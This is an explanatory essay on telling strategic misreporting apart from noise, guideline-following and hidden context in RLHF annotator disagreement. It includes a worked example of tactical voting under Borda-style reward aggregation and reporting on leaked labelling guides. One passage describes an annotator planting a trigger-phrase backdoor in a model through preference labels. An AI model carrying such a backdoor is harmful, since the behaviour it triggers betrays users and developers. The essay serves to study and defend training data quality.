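# Telling strategic misreporting from noise, guideline-following and hidden context when annotators disagree

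## Why annotators disagree, and why the labels alone do not show the cause

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. Chatbot developers rely on it because people can recognise a good answer far more easily than they can write rules for one. The annotators who make these judgements may be paid contractors, users of a product, or members of the public consulted on how an AI system should behave.

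Annotators disagree often. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two public datasets in which several people judged the same pair of responses. Leaving aside pairs on which nobody felt strongly, they found that people took opposite sides on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Such a split could come from carelessness, a real difference of opinion, a change in the labelling instructions, or a few people who answer falsely to push the model their way. A developer should respond differently to each of these causes, but each can produce exactly the same labels.

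### How comparisons become a score

An annotator reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and picks the better one. If several people judge the same pair, the developer may combine their answers, for instance by majority vote. The developer then fits a reward model to these choices. The reward model is a program that assigns a numerical score to any response, including responses no annotator will read. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the AI system to produce high-scoring responses more often. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes the same four steps and notes that some newer methods skip the separate reward model but still train on people's preferences.

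Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how scores turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula. If the two responses have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that an annotator picks A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability rises towards 100% as the gap widens. Solving for the gap gives $r_A - r_B = \ln\big(P/(1-P)\big)$, so a response that wins 60% of its comparisons with another scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher. A win rate of 80% means a gap of about 1.39. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible under the formula.

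The last step can magnify the 0.41 gap in scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, ideally, this step makes the system's new probability of producing a response proportional to its old probability times $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the score and $\beta$ sets how strongly the developer optimises for it. Suppose the system used to produce A and B equally often. At $\beta = 1$ the trained system favours A by 60 to 40, just as the annotators did. At $\beta = 10$ it produces A about 58 times as often as B, so the minority's choice almost disappears. Whether that is a good result depends on why 40% of the labels favoured B.

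On the standard reading, they chose B by mistake. Halpern and colleagues point out that the method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as random noise around one shared truth. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), for example, puts the share of noise in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, at 38.97%. But Coyne reports that Anthropic mostly let its annotators interpret those two words as they saw fit. Honest people will differ under such a policy, and a method that assumes one right answer per pair will probably count some of their differences as noise.

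### Sorting the causes by two questions

Strategic misreporting differs from other causes of disagreement in that the annotator departs from their own judgement of the two responses in order to change what the model learns.

| Cause | Own judgement? | Departure meant to change the model? | What produces the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden context | Yes | No departure | A sincere judgement that depends on something missing from the data |
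| Noise | No | No | A slip that would vary on a second try |
| Guideline-following | Not necessarily | No | The labelling instructions |
| Pay-driven misreporting | No | No | A wish to earn more or work less |
| Strategic misreporting | No | Yes | A wish to steer the model |

Hidden context is anything that affects an answer but does not reach the reward model, such as who answered or for what purpose. One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long. An annotator who wants a quick answer and one who wants a thorough answer can both report honestly and still disagree, and their labels do not record what each of them wanted.

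Guideline-following is harder to classify, because whether it is a fault for annotators to depart from their own taste depends on what the developer asked for. OpenAI's researchers, in a passage that Coyne quotes, wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". An annotator who set personal taste aside was doing the job properly on that project, but on the Anthropic project would have withheld what the researchers hoped to collect. Guideline-following also overlaps with hidden context, because the instructions become a missing variable if nobody records which ones an annotator worked under.

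Pay-driven misreporting is deliberate, unlike noise, but its purpose is to earn money. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) observe in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers often pay per example, which gives annotators a reason to cut corners. The resulting labels may look like noise, if annotators click at random, or like a firm opinion, if they always choose the longer response because length is quick to check. The remedies are changes to pay, workload and quality control. Reducing an annotator's influence over the model would not help, because the annotator is not trying to influence it.

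*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) defines strategic misreporting exactly. Each annotator has a true set of weights, $\theta^*$, which determines how highly they would score any response. An honest annotator's labels follow the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula with those weights. A strategic annotator labels as if they had different weights, $\tilde\theta$, chosen to bring the finished model closer to what $\theta^*$ favours. Kleine Buening and colleagues considered but rejected defining misreporting as flipping individual labels, because a person who flips a label may only be correcting a mistake.

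Under this definition, labels from someone who pretends to hold $\tilde\theta$ have the same probability distribution as labels from someone who really holds it. No statistical method can tell the two people apart without other information, however many labels it uses. A liar might still be detectable if they imitate $\tilde\theta$ badly, for example by labelling erratically.

### Deliberate misreporting in published taxonomies

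Most taxonomies of annotator disagreement have no category for an answer that somebody falsified to influence a model. Some exclude it by definition. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) coined the influential term "human label variation" for disagreement that deserves to be kept, on the assumption that people usually give their best judgement. Plank treats the rest as error and gives lapses of attention as the example. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, divide disagreement into noise, which obscures a true label, and signal, which comes from the annotators' own beliefs and experience. They advise treating disagreement as noise where a task has an objective answer and mostly as signal where it calls for personal judgement. Under that advice, a strategic answer to a question about sexist language, for example, would be preserved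 as signal.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues sorted disagreements into ten causes in four classes: underspecified prompts, response style, refusals and errors. They read the prompts and responses and worked out what had probably divided the annotators. One disagreement could have several causes. Differences over length played a part in 38% of the disagreements they sampled from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%. This is good evidence against the view that disagreement is mostly carelessness, but strategic misreporting is missing from the list because the method cannot reveal motives. They would have classified a tactical vote for the shorter response as a disagreement over length.

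Statistical decompositions have a similar limit. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) splits the variation in labels into item difficulty, stable differences between annotators, and patterns of agreement between particular pairs. In its case study, the stable differences and the pair patterns mattered a good deal, which the paper takes as evidence that several internally consistent interpretations coexist. That may be right, but annotators who pursue the same aim by the same tactic would also agree with one another reliably, and the decomposition would assign their agreement to the same components.

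The broader surveys do include financial motives. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) studied the labelling of abusive online comments and grouped the reasons for disagreement under differences between raters, problems in the comments, unclear instructions and randomness. Its list includes raters who scan for swear words to finish faster, and raters abroad who pose as Americans to get better pay. The two earlier taxonomies it summarises in most detail range from careless errors and vague instructions to ambiguity and subjectivity, but neither mentions steering. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviewed more than 110 works and grouped the sources of disagreement into data, task and annotator factors. The only strategic behaviour it lists is that annotators may choose labels to maximise their pay.

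Research on crowdsourcing and on security describes annotators who act as saboteurs. In *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015) call workers malicious if they have ulterior motives that depart from the instructions, which includes both people who sabotage a task and people who rush it for the money. In their survey of 1,000 crowd workers, 432 failed at least one of two simple attention checks, but they note that failing a check does not make a worker malicious. Casper and colleagues describe the threat closest to the one at issue here, though in a catalogue of problems with RLHF rather than of reasons for disagreement. Their example is an annotator who prefers harmful behaviour whenever a certain trigger phrase appears and so plants a hidden weakness in the model. They add that nobody yet knew how feasible such attacks were. This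 attacker wants to damage the system, whereas the strategic annotator of Kleine Buening and colleagues may be an ordinary person with an ordinary preference who has noticed that exaggeration works.

None of this shows that strategic misreporting is common, or that it is rare. Taxonomies that cannot register it supply no evidence either way.

### One 60% majority with four explanations

Suppose that 100 annotators each compare A with B, and 60 of the labels favour A. Any of these stories would produce that result:

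- (a) Everyone prefers A, but each person picks the wrong response 40% of the time.
- (b) Sixty people prefer A and 40 prefer B. All report their views accurately and would do so again.
- (c) Sixty people worked from instructions that favour A, perhaps "prefer the fuller answer", and 40 from a version that favours B. All followed their instructions.
- (d) Eighty people prefer A to B. For 20 of them, however, the favourite is a third response, C, and they report B in order to hurt A.

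The reward model learns the same gap of 0.41 under each explanation. Agreement between annotators, the usual quality statistic, does not distinguish the explanations either, because two labels drawn at random match with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, in every case.

The developer should draw a different conclusion in each case. If everyone prefers A but often errs, the formula is working as its designers intended, and more labels will confirm that A is better. If the 60–40 split reflects stable preferences, the developer has to decide how to serve the minority, perhaps by offering both kinds of response. Even honest comparisons don't show how much each side cares, and in general they cannot reveal which response has the higher average value to people. If annotators followed two sets of instructions, the 60% reflects only how the developer divided the work. If 20 people voted tactically,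 honest votes would have given a gap of 1.39, more than three times the gap the reward model learned.

The tactical story needs more explanation, since lowering A seems a strange way to help C. It works because of how reward models combine comparisons. Halpern and colleagues restate an old result: with unlimited data, and freedom to give every response its own score, Bradley-Terry-Luce training ranks responses by their Borda count, meaning the average rate at which each one beats the others. A loss to B therefore drags A down in its contest with C. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite earlier work that had already noticed the incentive this creates. Here is a set of preferences under which the tactic succeeds, with the three responses meeting equally often:

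| Annotators | True ranking | Reported ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | A, C, B | A, C, B |
| 20 | C, A, B | C, B, A |
| 10 | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| 10 | C, B, A | C, B, A |

If everyone is honest, A beats B in 80% of comparisons and C in 60%, for an average of 70%. C beats A in 40% and B in 90%, for an average of 65%, so A ranks first. After the 20 tactical voters move B above A, A's average falls to 60% while C's stays at 65%. C now ranks first, as the tactical voters wanted.

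Collecting the comparisons with C would not have exposed them, because their reported ranking is coherent and ten other people in the group sincerely hold it.

### Data that separates the four explanations

Repeat consistency, the rate at which a person gives the same answer when shown the same item again, identifies the careless group (a). A person who errs 40% of the time is right both times in 36% of cases (0.6 × 0.6) and wrong both times in 16% (0.4 × 0.4), so their answers match 52% of the time. In the other three groups, answers match 100% of the time, provided that people see the item again under the same instructions and with the same stakes.

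The error rate can also be calculated from repeat consistency. If repeat consistency is $c$, and errors are independent and equally likely for everyone, the error rate is $\big(1-\sqrt{2c-1}\big)/2$. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language-labelling tasks in which annotators were inconsistent about 25% of the time. If that figure carried over to a choice between two responses, $c$ would be 75% and the error rate about 15%. Errors at that rate would turn a unanimous preference for A into an 85–15 split, which is much less disagreement than 60–40. To get 60% of labels for A, about 64% of people would have to favour A in their settled answers and 36% B, so most of the disagreement would still need an explanation other than noise.

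Consistency on repeated items is hard to interpret. People may remember their earlier answers, which inflates consistency, and a worker who always clicks the left-hand response will look consistent unless the repeat swaps the order. Low consistency is also ambiguous. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that an annotator's state during the work shifts the labels, in which case a person could answer sincerely both times and still differ. High consistency does not show that annotators answered the same question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) sorts responses into absent preferences, preferences constructed on the spot, failures of the measuring instrument, and genuine preferences. It warns that an annotator who consistently reads "helpful" as "informative" and another who consistently reads it as "emotionally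 supportive" will both pass every consistency check. Detecting this difference takes interviews or an analysis of how different groups respond to the same items.

The developer can detect (c) from a record of which instructions each annotator saw. Sorting the labels by version shows that A wins 100% under one version and 0% under the other, so the apparent disagreement disappears. If the record is missing, the developer could give the same people the other version and check whether their answers flip.

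That leaves the sincere split (b) and the tactical one (d), and more detail about the annotators may mislead. Suppose the votes for B come mainly from one profession. Its members may sincerely prefer B, or they may favor C and so have a reason to hold A back. The two explanations predict different labels only if there is a change in what people have at stake or in the rule that combines their answers. For example, if annotators believe that their choice between A and B will not affect C's chances, A's share stays at 60% under (b) but rises to 80% under (d), because the 20 tactical voters no longer have a reason to report B.

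Changing the aggregation rule can also remove the incentive to misreport. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce each pair to its majority winner before training, which in effect ranks responses by the number of head-to-head contests they win. Under that rule the tactic in the table fails, because A still beats both B and C by 60 to 40 after the false reports. Annotators who understood this would have no reason to misreport in this case, although other sets of preferences would allow other tactics. The developer has to announce the change, because annotators who don't know about it would label as before.

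### The order of checks

The order of the tests matters because they depend on one another. Labels may shift when the stakes change because people take less care over questions that do not count, and a developer who has not measured carelessness could mistake that shift for a sign that annotators have stopped misreporting strategically. The early checks are also easier to run, since they use existing records or a few extra questions, while the last requires an experiment.

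1. Find the instructions that applied to each label, including revisions and any advice on hard cases, and compare annotators only within the same version.
2. Show a sample of items to the same people again, with the order of the responses swapped, and include some questions with obvious answers. This gives an error rate and catches much of the pay-driven clicking. Work out how much of the disagreement the error rate can explain.
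3. For what remains, record who answered, for what purpose, and how they understood the criteria, and see whether the split follows any of these.
4. If a stable split persists and some annotators could plausibly gain by moving the model, vary the stakes or the combining rule for a random part of the group and compare the answers.

Most existing datasets do not allow even the second check, which requires the same person to have rated identical or similar items more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues chose the two datasets they analysed because they contained such repeats, and found that the more widely used preference datasets rarely do. A developer who wants to know why annotators disagree therefore has to plan for these checks before collecting labels.

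## Checking what the labelling instructions asked for

An annotator who enjoys flattery from a chatbot may still mark it down because the labelling guide treats it as a fault, which is what the developer asked for. These labels would look false to an interviewer who later learned that the annotator likes flattery, and they would fit Kleine Buening and colleagues' definition of strategic misreporting except for the motive. But a penalty or voting rule meant to stop such labels would make the data worse.

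This explanation is the natural one to check first, because the developer wrote the instructions or hired the firm that did, and so can test it without guessing at anybody's motives.

### Asking for an opinion or imposing a standard

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of labelling project. Descriptive instructions invite annotators to use their own judgement, so the labels work like a survey of opinion. Prescriptive instructions ask annotators to apply one standard, set out in the guidelines, even if they disagree with it. A social media company that wants software to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive instructions.

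To compare the two, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
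| Control | Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement. It is low in the descriptive group because one label was much more common than the other. The two figures together imply that about 67% of pairs of labels would have matched by chance.

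Annotators were assigned to groups at random, so private opinions in the prescriptive group were presumably about as varied as in the descriptive one. The extra 20 points of agreement therefore come from the guidelines. Nobody answered both questions, so we don't know how many people overrode a firm opinion and how many didn't have one. The effect may also be unusually large, because Röttger and colleagues chose only posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, so there was more disagreement for the guidelines to remove than in ordinary data.

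The control group matters most for diagnosis because its members disagreed as much as people giving their opinions, and on much the same posts, even though they had a definition and a question that sounded objective. A developer can therefore believe that it imposed a standard when it collected opinions. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 datasets of abusive language and could not clearly assign two of them to either approach. One of those two was the source of the posts in their experiment. Its creators had supplied a brief definition that depended partly on the writer's perceived intent.

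In a prescriptive project, disagreement signals a fault in how annotators applied the guidelines or in the guidelines themselves, while in a descriptive project it may be what the developer wanted to measure. High agreement doesn't guarantee useful labels. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a study of television violence whose strict rules produced high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a classification few viewers would have agreed with.

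### What developers have told annotators to do

Some of the best-documented labelling instructions are no longer in use. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors. When the contractors labelled training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, but still to favour a much more helpful response if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and did not concern a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice.

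Given a harmful request and two responses, one that complies and one that declines, a contractor who followed the instructions carefully would probably have chosen the first during training and the second during evaluation, without changing their mind. The finished models mostly complied with such requests, which Ouyang and colleagues called perhaps their greatest limitation. They also suspected that the models hedged too much because they had told contractors to reward "epistemic humility", or openness about uncertainty. When a user asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT listed factors and possible outcomes instead of saying that the pumpkin would very likely explode. A developer who saw only the labels might have concluded that the contractors liked evasive answers.

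Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reported that contractors judged the helpfulness of Bard's answers on six-point guidelines that covered matters such as specificity, freshness and coherence. They also had to watch for misleading content, but they could rely on what they already knew or a quick web search and did not need to do a rigorous fact check. One sample answer about Michael Jackson dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, and Google classed the mistake as minor. A rater who noticed the wrong date and let it pass was following the rules, though an outside auditor would probably have recorded carelessness. Google said that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead, which suggests that raters did not always know what their ratings were for.

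Recent guides also set rules on style. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked documents for contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies to real users. The contractors read a prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and criticise several responses. OpenAI asks for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", and uses the ratings to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less inclined to present itself as human. Contractors must largely decide for themselves what counts as "appropriately warm", so a single guide can set a standard on some points while leaving others to the contractor's opinion.

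At Microsoft, contractors compare two AI edits of a picture that a user uploaded. Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Copilot Prompts Are Read by Human Contractors* (2026), which summarises reporting by the news site 404 Media, lists four criteria: whether the edit follows the user's instructions, whether it leaves the rest of the image unchanged, whether it has visible flaws, and overall quality. Many of the requests are sexual. On those criteria alone, a contractor who finds a request repugnant should still favour the edit that carries it out better.

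The most openly political guide comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, published in February 2025, reported that xAI told the "tutors" who rate its chatbot Grok to look out for "woke ideology", and gave them ten principles, including being unbiased and not moralising. In one of the guide's rated sample answers, Grok said that racism against white people is possible, then added that its effects may differ from those of racism against marginalised groups. xAI rated this a violation, saying the "yes" should have stayed "a hard yes". A tutor who thought the longer answer more accurate would have had to mark it down. Four workers told Business Insider that the training seemed to favour right-wing beliefs, while another, who had worked in the industry before, called it "very normal work".

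Apple's case is a dispute over whether rewording the guidelines changed the policy. 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* summarises Politico's comparison of a 2024 guide with its March 2025 replacement. The new guide dropped sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism" and added diversity policies, vaccines, elections and several territorial conflicts to a list of sensitive topics. Apple denied that it had shifted its approach. Transperfect, the contractor that employs the annotators, said it had received more than 70 updates in a year and that none had changed any policy. Even if that is true, the annotators' instructions changed more than once a week on average.

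### Tagging each label with its instructions

Before a developer can tell whether the instructions explain a disagreement, it has to know which instructions applied to which label. It first needs to collect every version of the instructions, including the official guide, worked examples and training exercises. Ouyang and colleagues answered contractors' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, so the chat log should be collected too. The developer also needs the rules for people who check the annotators' work, because those rules influence which labels are kept. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found that reviewers on OpenAI projects work from their own written rules.

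The next step is to record which version of the guidelines each label was made under. The label's date is a poor substitute, since some annotators will start using a revision later than others. Revisions can also come close together. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) reported that Apple's guide, about 170 pages long, went from version 3.1 to version 3.2 in seven weeks. Annotators can also record which guidelines they relied on for each item, as in *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024). Ordinary labelling loses this information. Recording it takes more effort, but it could help a developer trace a disagreement to a single rule.

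With the tags in place, the developer compares agreement between people who used the same version of the guide with agreement between people who used different versions. This requires several labels on the same items, but most InstructGPT comparisons had only one because more would have cost too much. Comparing old items labelled under the old guide with new items labelled under the new one is unreliable, because the prompts and the AI system will also have changed. It is safer to take a few hundred items and randomly assign annotators to the versions, as Röttger and colleagues did.

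Finally, the developer asks a sample of annotators which response they prefer on items they have already labelled and, separately, which response the instructions require. Suppose an annotator submitted B.

| Own preference | Answer they think the instructions require | Likely reading of the submitted B |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | Guideline-following |
| B | A | Personal taste overrode the instructions |
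| A | A | The instructions do not explain it |
| B | B | No conflict to explain |

The third row covers slips and hurried clicking as well as sabotage. One contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst response on purpose to damage the training, which no labelling guide would explain. The guide's author should also answer the second question, since annotators may have misunderstood the guide. It helps to ask the two questions on different days and to promise that the answers will not affect pay. People may still adjust their stated preferences to match what they submitted, and a determined liar can lie again, so the survey is more useful for clearing annotators who followed the guide than for catching dishonest ones.

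### An instruction change that looks like noise

Suppose that a developer used two versions of a guide equally often. Two people working from the same version agree on 85% of items, and two people working from different versions agree on 50%. If the developer ignores the versions and draws two labels at random for each item, half of the pairs will come from the same version and half from different versions:

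$$0.5 \times 85\% + 0.5 \times 50\% = 67.5\%$$

If each item has one right answer and annotators err independently, as is usually assumed, 67.5% agreement implies that each annotator errs about 20% of the time. For labels made under the same version of the instructions, the same calculation gives 8%. More than half of the apparent error rate therefore comes from the revision of the instructions.

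Agreement of 50% across versions can occur without any guessing by the annotators. If everyone errs 8% of the time, people using different versions will agree 85% of the time where both versions require the same answer and 15% of the time where they require opposite answers. At that error rate, average agreement of 50% means that the versions conflict on half of the items.

The effect on the reward model is worse than the pooled figure suggests. Where the versions of the instructions conflict, the labels split evenly and the two responses get equal scores. Where the versions agree, about 92% of labels favour the same response, and the scores differ by about 2.4. The model therefore learns no preference on the questions where the developer cared enough to change the instructions.

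A less even mixture is harder to notice. If 10% of labels come from the new version, 82% of random pairs share a version and pooled agreement is 78.7%. Ouyang and colleagues described the 72.6% agreement among their training contractors as quite high, so a developer could easily accept 78.7% without looking for a cause.

### Repairing labels when the instructions are the cause

If the new version of the instructions replaced a mistaken one, the developer need only replace the old labels where the two versions conflict. In the example where both versions were used equally, that is a quarter of all the labels. If both versions served a purpose, as at OpenAI in 2022, the developer should keep the two sets of labels separate or give the reward model the version as an input. Researchers have studied a similar problem by mixing helpfulness and harmlessness labels without marking which was which.

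Some standard remedies for noise would do harm here. A majority vote would impose whichever version of the instructions more annotators happened to use. Giving less weight to annotators who often disagree with the majority would penalise those who used the rarer version, however accurately they applied it.

Vague instructions need a different fix. Kraus and Kroll advise running a small pilot to see whether clarifying the instructions settles the disagreement or the task depends on personal judgement. If clarification settles it, the developer should rewrite the guide. If the task depends on judgement, more rules would only recreate the problem in the television study. If the developer wanted to know what people prefer but imposed a standard on them, reanalysing the labels can't recover their preferences, and the developer will have to ask again.

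### The power of whoever writes the guide

A critic might say that this procedure is too lenient on developers, because annotators who obey the instructions suppress their own views. It is then hard to tell from the labels whose values the model is learning, and whoever writes the instructions is best placed to steer it.

Whoever writes the labelling guide can affect more of the data than any single annotator. If 40 annotators share the work equally, one who falsifies every label affects 2.5% of the data, while a sentence in the guide can affect the work of all 40 without anyone lying. The guide's author may also influence more than human annotators. CBS News noted in an article on Grok that AI systems can also use developers' manuals to evaluate a chatbot's responses. Google told the Guardian that ratings help to measure its systems but do not directly affect its models, in a report that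 Casilli reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. Even so, whoever defines a good rating influences what the company counts as an improvement.

The claim about concealment is weaker. Röttger and colleagues argue that a written standard is more open to challenge than the opinions of unknown annotators, because people can read it and object. That is true only if people can get a copy, and most of what outsiders know about the guides at OpenAI, xAI and Apple comes from leaks and reporters. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public and dated statement of how the company's models should behave, is a partial remedy because readers can compare its versions. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow such documents, mentions, for example, a revision that "explicitly embraces intellectual freedom". But OpenAI addresses its rules to the model, and they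 do not show what contractors were looking at when they chose between two responses. In Apple's case, publishing both guides would let readers judge whether the policy had changed.

Publishing the labelling guides and comparing their versions would still not show how a developer chose its annotators. OpenAI selected its InstructGPT contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, with a rough cut-off of 75%, and one xAI worker believed that the company's training process filtered out people with left-leaning views. A developer that hires people who share its outlook can ask only for their honest opinions and still get the labels it wants.

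## Measuring careless errors and unstable answers

Two annotators who worked from the same instructions may still disagree because one of them slipped. Repeated items show how often that happens.

### From repeated items to an error rate

Suppose that a person has a settled answer to a choice between A and B, but reports the wrong one with probability $e$ each time, independently. The two answers match if both are right or both are wrong, so repeat consistency is

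$$c = (1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e(1-e)$$

If the error rate $e$ is 10%, the consistency $c$ is 82%. Conversely, a developer who observes 82% consistency can infer a 10% error rate, as long as people are right more often than wrong.

Two people who share the same true answer and each err 10% of the time will agree 82% of the time. If annotators agree only 65% of the time, error leaves 17 points unexplained. Two people with opposite true answers still agree 18% of the time, when exactly one of them errs, so they are 64 points less likely to agree than a pair who share the same true answer. About 27% of pairs (17/64) must therefore have opposite true answers to bring agreement down to 65%. If all items were alike, people's true answers would split about 84 to 16.

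A developer needs roughly 550 repeated judgements to measure an error rate of 10% to within two points either way. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots to use remembered details about them, had only 75 repeated judgements. Ten participants came back after three days and judged the same pairs of responses without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 cases, or 68%, which corresponds to an error rate of 20% under the formula. With so few cases, anything from about 13% to 31% is plausible. The 20% is probably too high, because participants could answer "about the same" the second time, and the study counted that as a mismatch.

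People were more consistent when they had called one response "much better" (34 of 46) than when they had called it "slightly better" (17 of 29). The samples are too small to confirm this difference, but it would be surprising if close calls were as stable as clear ones.

### Ways the estimate goes wrong

Remembered answers can make the estimated error rate much too low. Suppose the true error rate is 10%, but on half of the repeats people give their first answer again from memory. Consistency rises to 91%, and the formula gives an error rate of about 5%. The developer would then find 26 points of unexplained disagreement instead of 17, and might suspect deliberate misreporting to explain the difference.

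Uneven difficulty has a similar effect. If a person is certain about four-fifths of the items and flips a coin on the rest, the average error rate is 10%, but consistency is 90% and the formula again gives about 5%. Comparisons between people can also fail. If two such people share all their true answers but are unsure about different items, they will agree only 80% of the time. This is ten points below each person's own consistency, and the gap looks like a difference of opinion. Repeating each difficult item with several people would show whether they find the same ones hard.

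Measured consistency also depends on which items are repeated. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes a scholar who annotated the grammar of medieval Latin documents alone and, when the same phrases recurred weeks or months later, made the same decisions at least 99% of the time. The paper warns that consistency is easiest on recurring phrases, and that a second annotator might not have made the same decisions. A developer who repeats only short, simple prompts will likewise overstate how consistent annotators are.

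Finally, people may change their standards between the two sessions. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's function, then repeated the task months later. The divisions stayed much the same, but the labels changed systematically, with much the same sequence of functions shifted by one step. The formula would count these changes as errors.

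When annotators repeat a set of comparisons, random slips should switch about as many answers from the longer response to the shorter one as the reverse. If most of the changes go in one direction, the annotators' standards have probably shifted.

### Attention checks

Attention checks take less work than repeats because a single answer is enough. The developer includes items with an obvious right answer and checks who gets them wrong. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in AI judges, altered responses so that they deserved low scores on particular criteria. The study removed annotators who repeatedly failed to notice and had other people redo their work. It also compared the annotators' scores on 210 items with those of a more expert team.

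Repeated failures on checks are better grounds for dismissing an annotator than a single failure. Someone who errs 10% of the time will fail at least one of four checks 34% of the time, so a developer who dismissed people after one failure would lose about a third of its ordinary annotators. If the developer waited for two failures, it would lose only 5% of them and still catch 69% of those who choose between two responses at random.

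Passing attention checks shows that an annotator was reading, but it is weak evidence of how often they make errors on close calls. The checks also miss some workers who rush for the money, because these workers slow down for anything that looks like a test. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistent answers persist even among annotators who pass attention checks and judge unambiguous items consistently.

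### Answers with no settled opinion behind them

The formula assumes that each person has a true answer, but Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that they always do. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave seemingly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They looked for the same pattern in PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, and found 44 cases where a person's scores for identical replies to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They sorted the cases into four kinds.

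| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Cases | Example, with the scores one person gave | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion, but the task demands an answer | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made up on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the way of asking and interpret with caution |
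| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real view that may not yet be firm | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

The distinction between careless errors and unstable answers matters because collecting more labels helps only with careless errors. If people have settled answers and sometimes slip, an average over many labels will approach the settled answer, but if they have no opinion, the average will reflect whatever influenced them, such as the order of the responses.

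The classification is less secure. Ghafouri and colleagues assigned the categories by reading the exchanges and judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about them, without interviewing the annotators. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and other generic exchanges as non-attitudes and take this as support for the scheme, but generic content was one of their reasons for calling a case a non-attitude. The person who gave "Hi there!" a 10 may instead have misread the scale, which would produce the same data.

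The 44 cases also don't show how common such swings are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent. Their broader estimates for PRISM vary too much to give an error rate, from 20% of 683 pairs of similar items to 55% of about 44,000 in a robustness check.

### Harm ratings that change with the wording

PRISM tests whether people give the same answers over time. To test whether wording changes their answers, Ghafouri and colleagues used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which the same 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out seven pairs of similar prompts, which gave 673 observations of one person rating both prompts in a pair. They judged that the prompts in three pairs had the same meaning, and that in the other four pairs one prompt was more harmful, for instance because it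 asked for more graphic detail.

On the equivalent pairs, 47 of 281 observations (16.7%) differed by more than 30 points. On the other pairs, 31 of 392 (7.9%) went in the wrong direction by more than 15 points. These 78 strongly inconsistent observations are 11.6% of the total.

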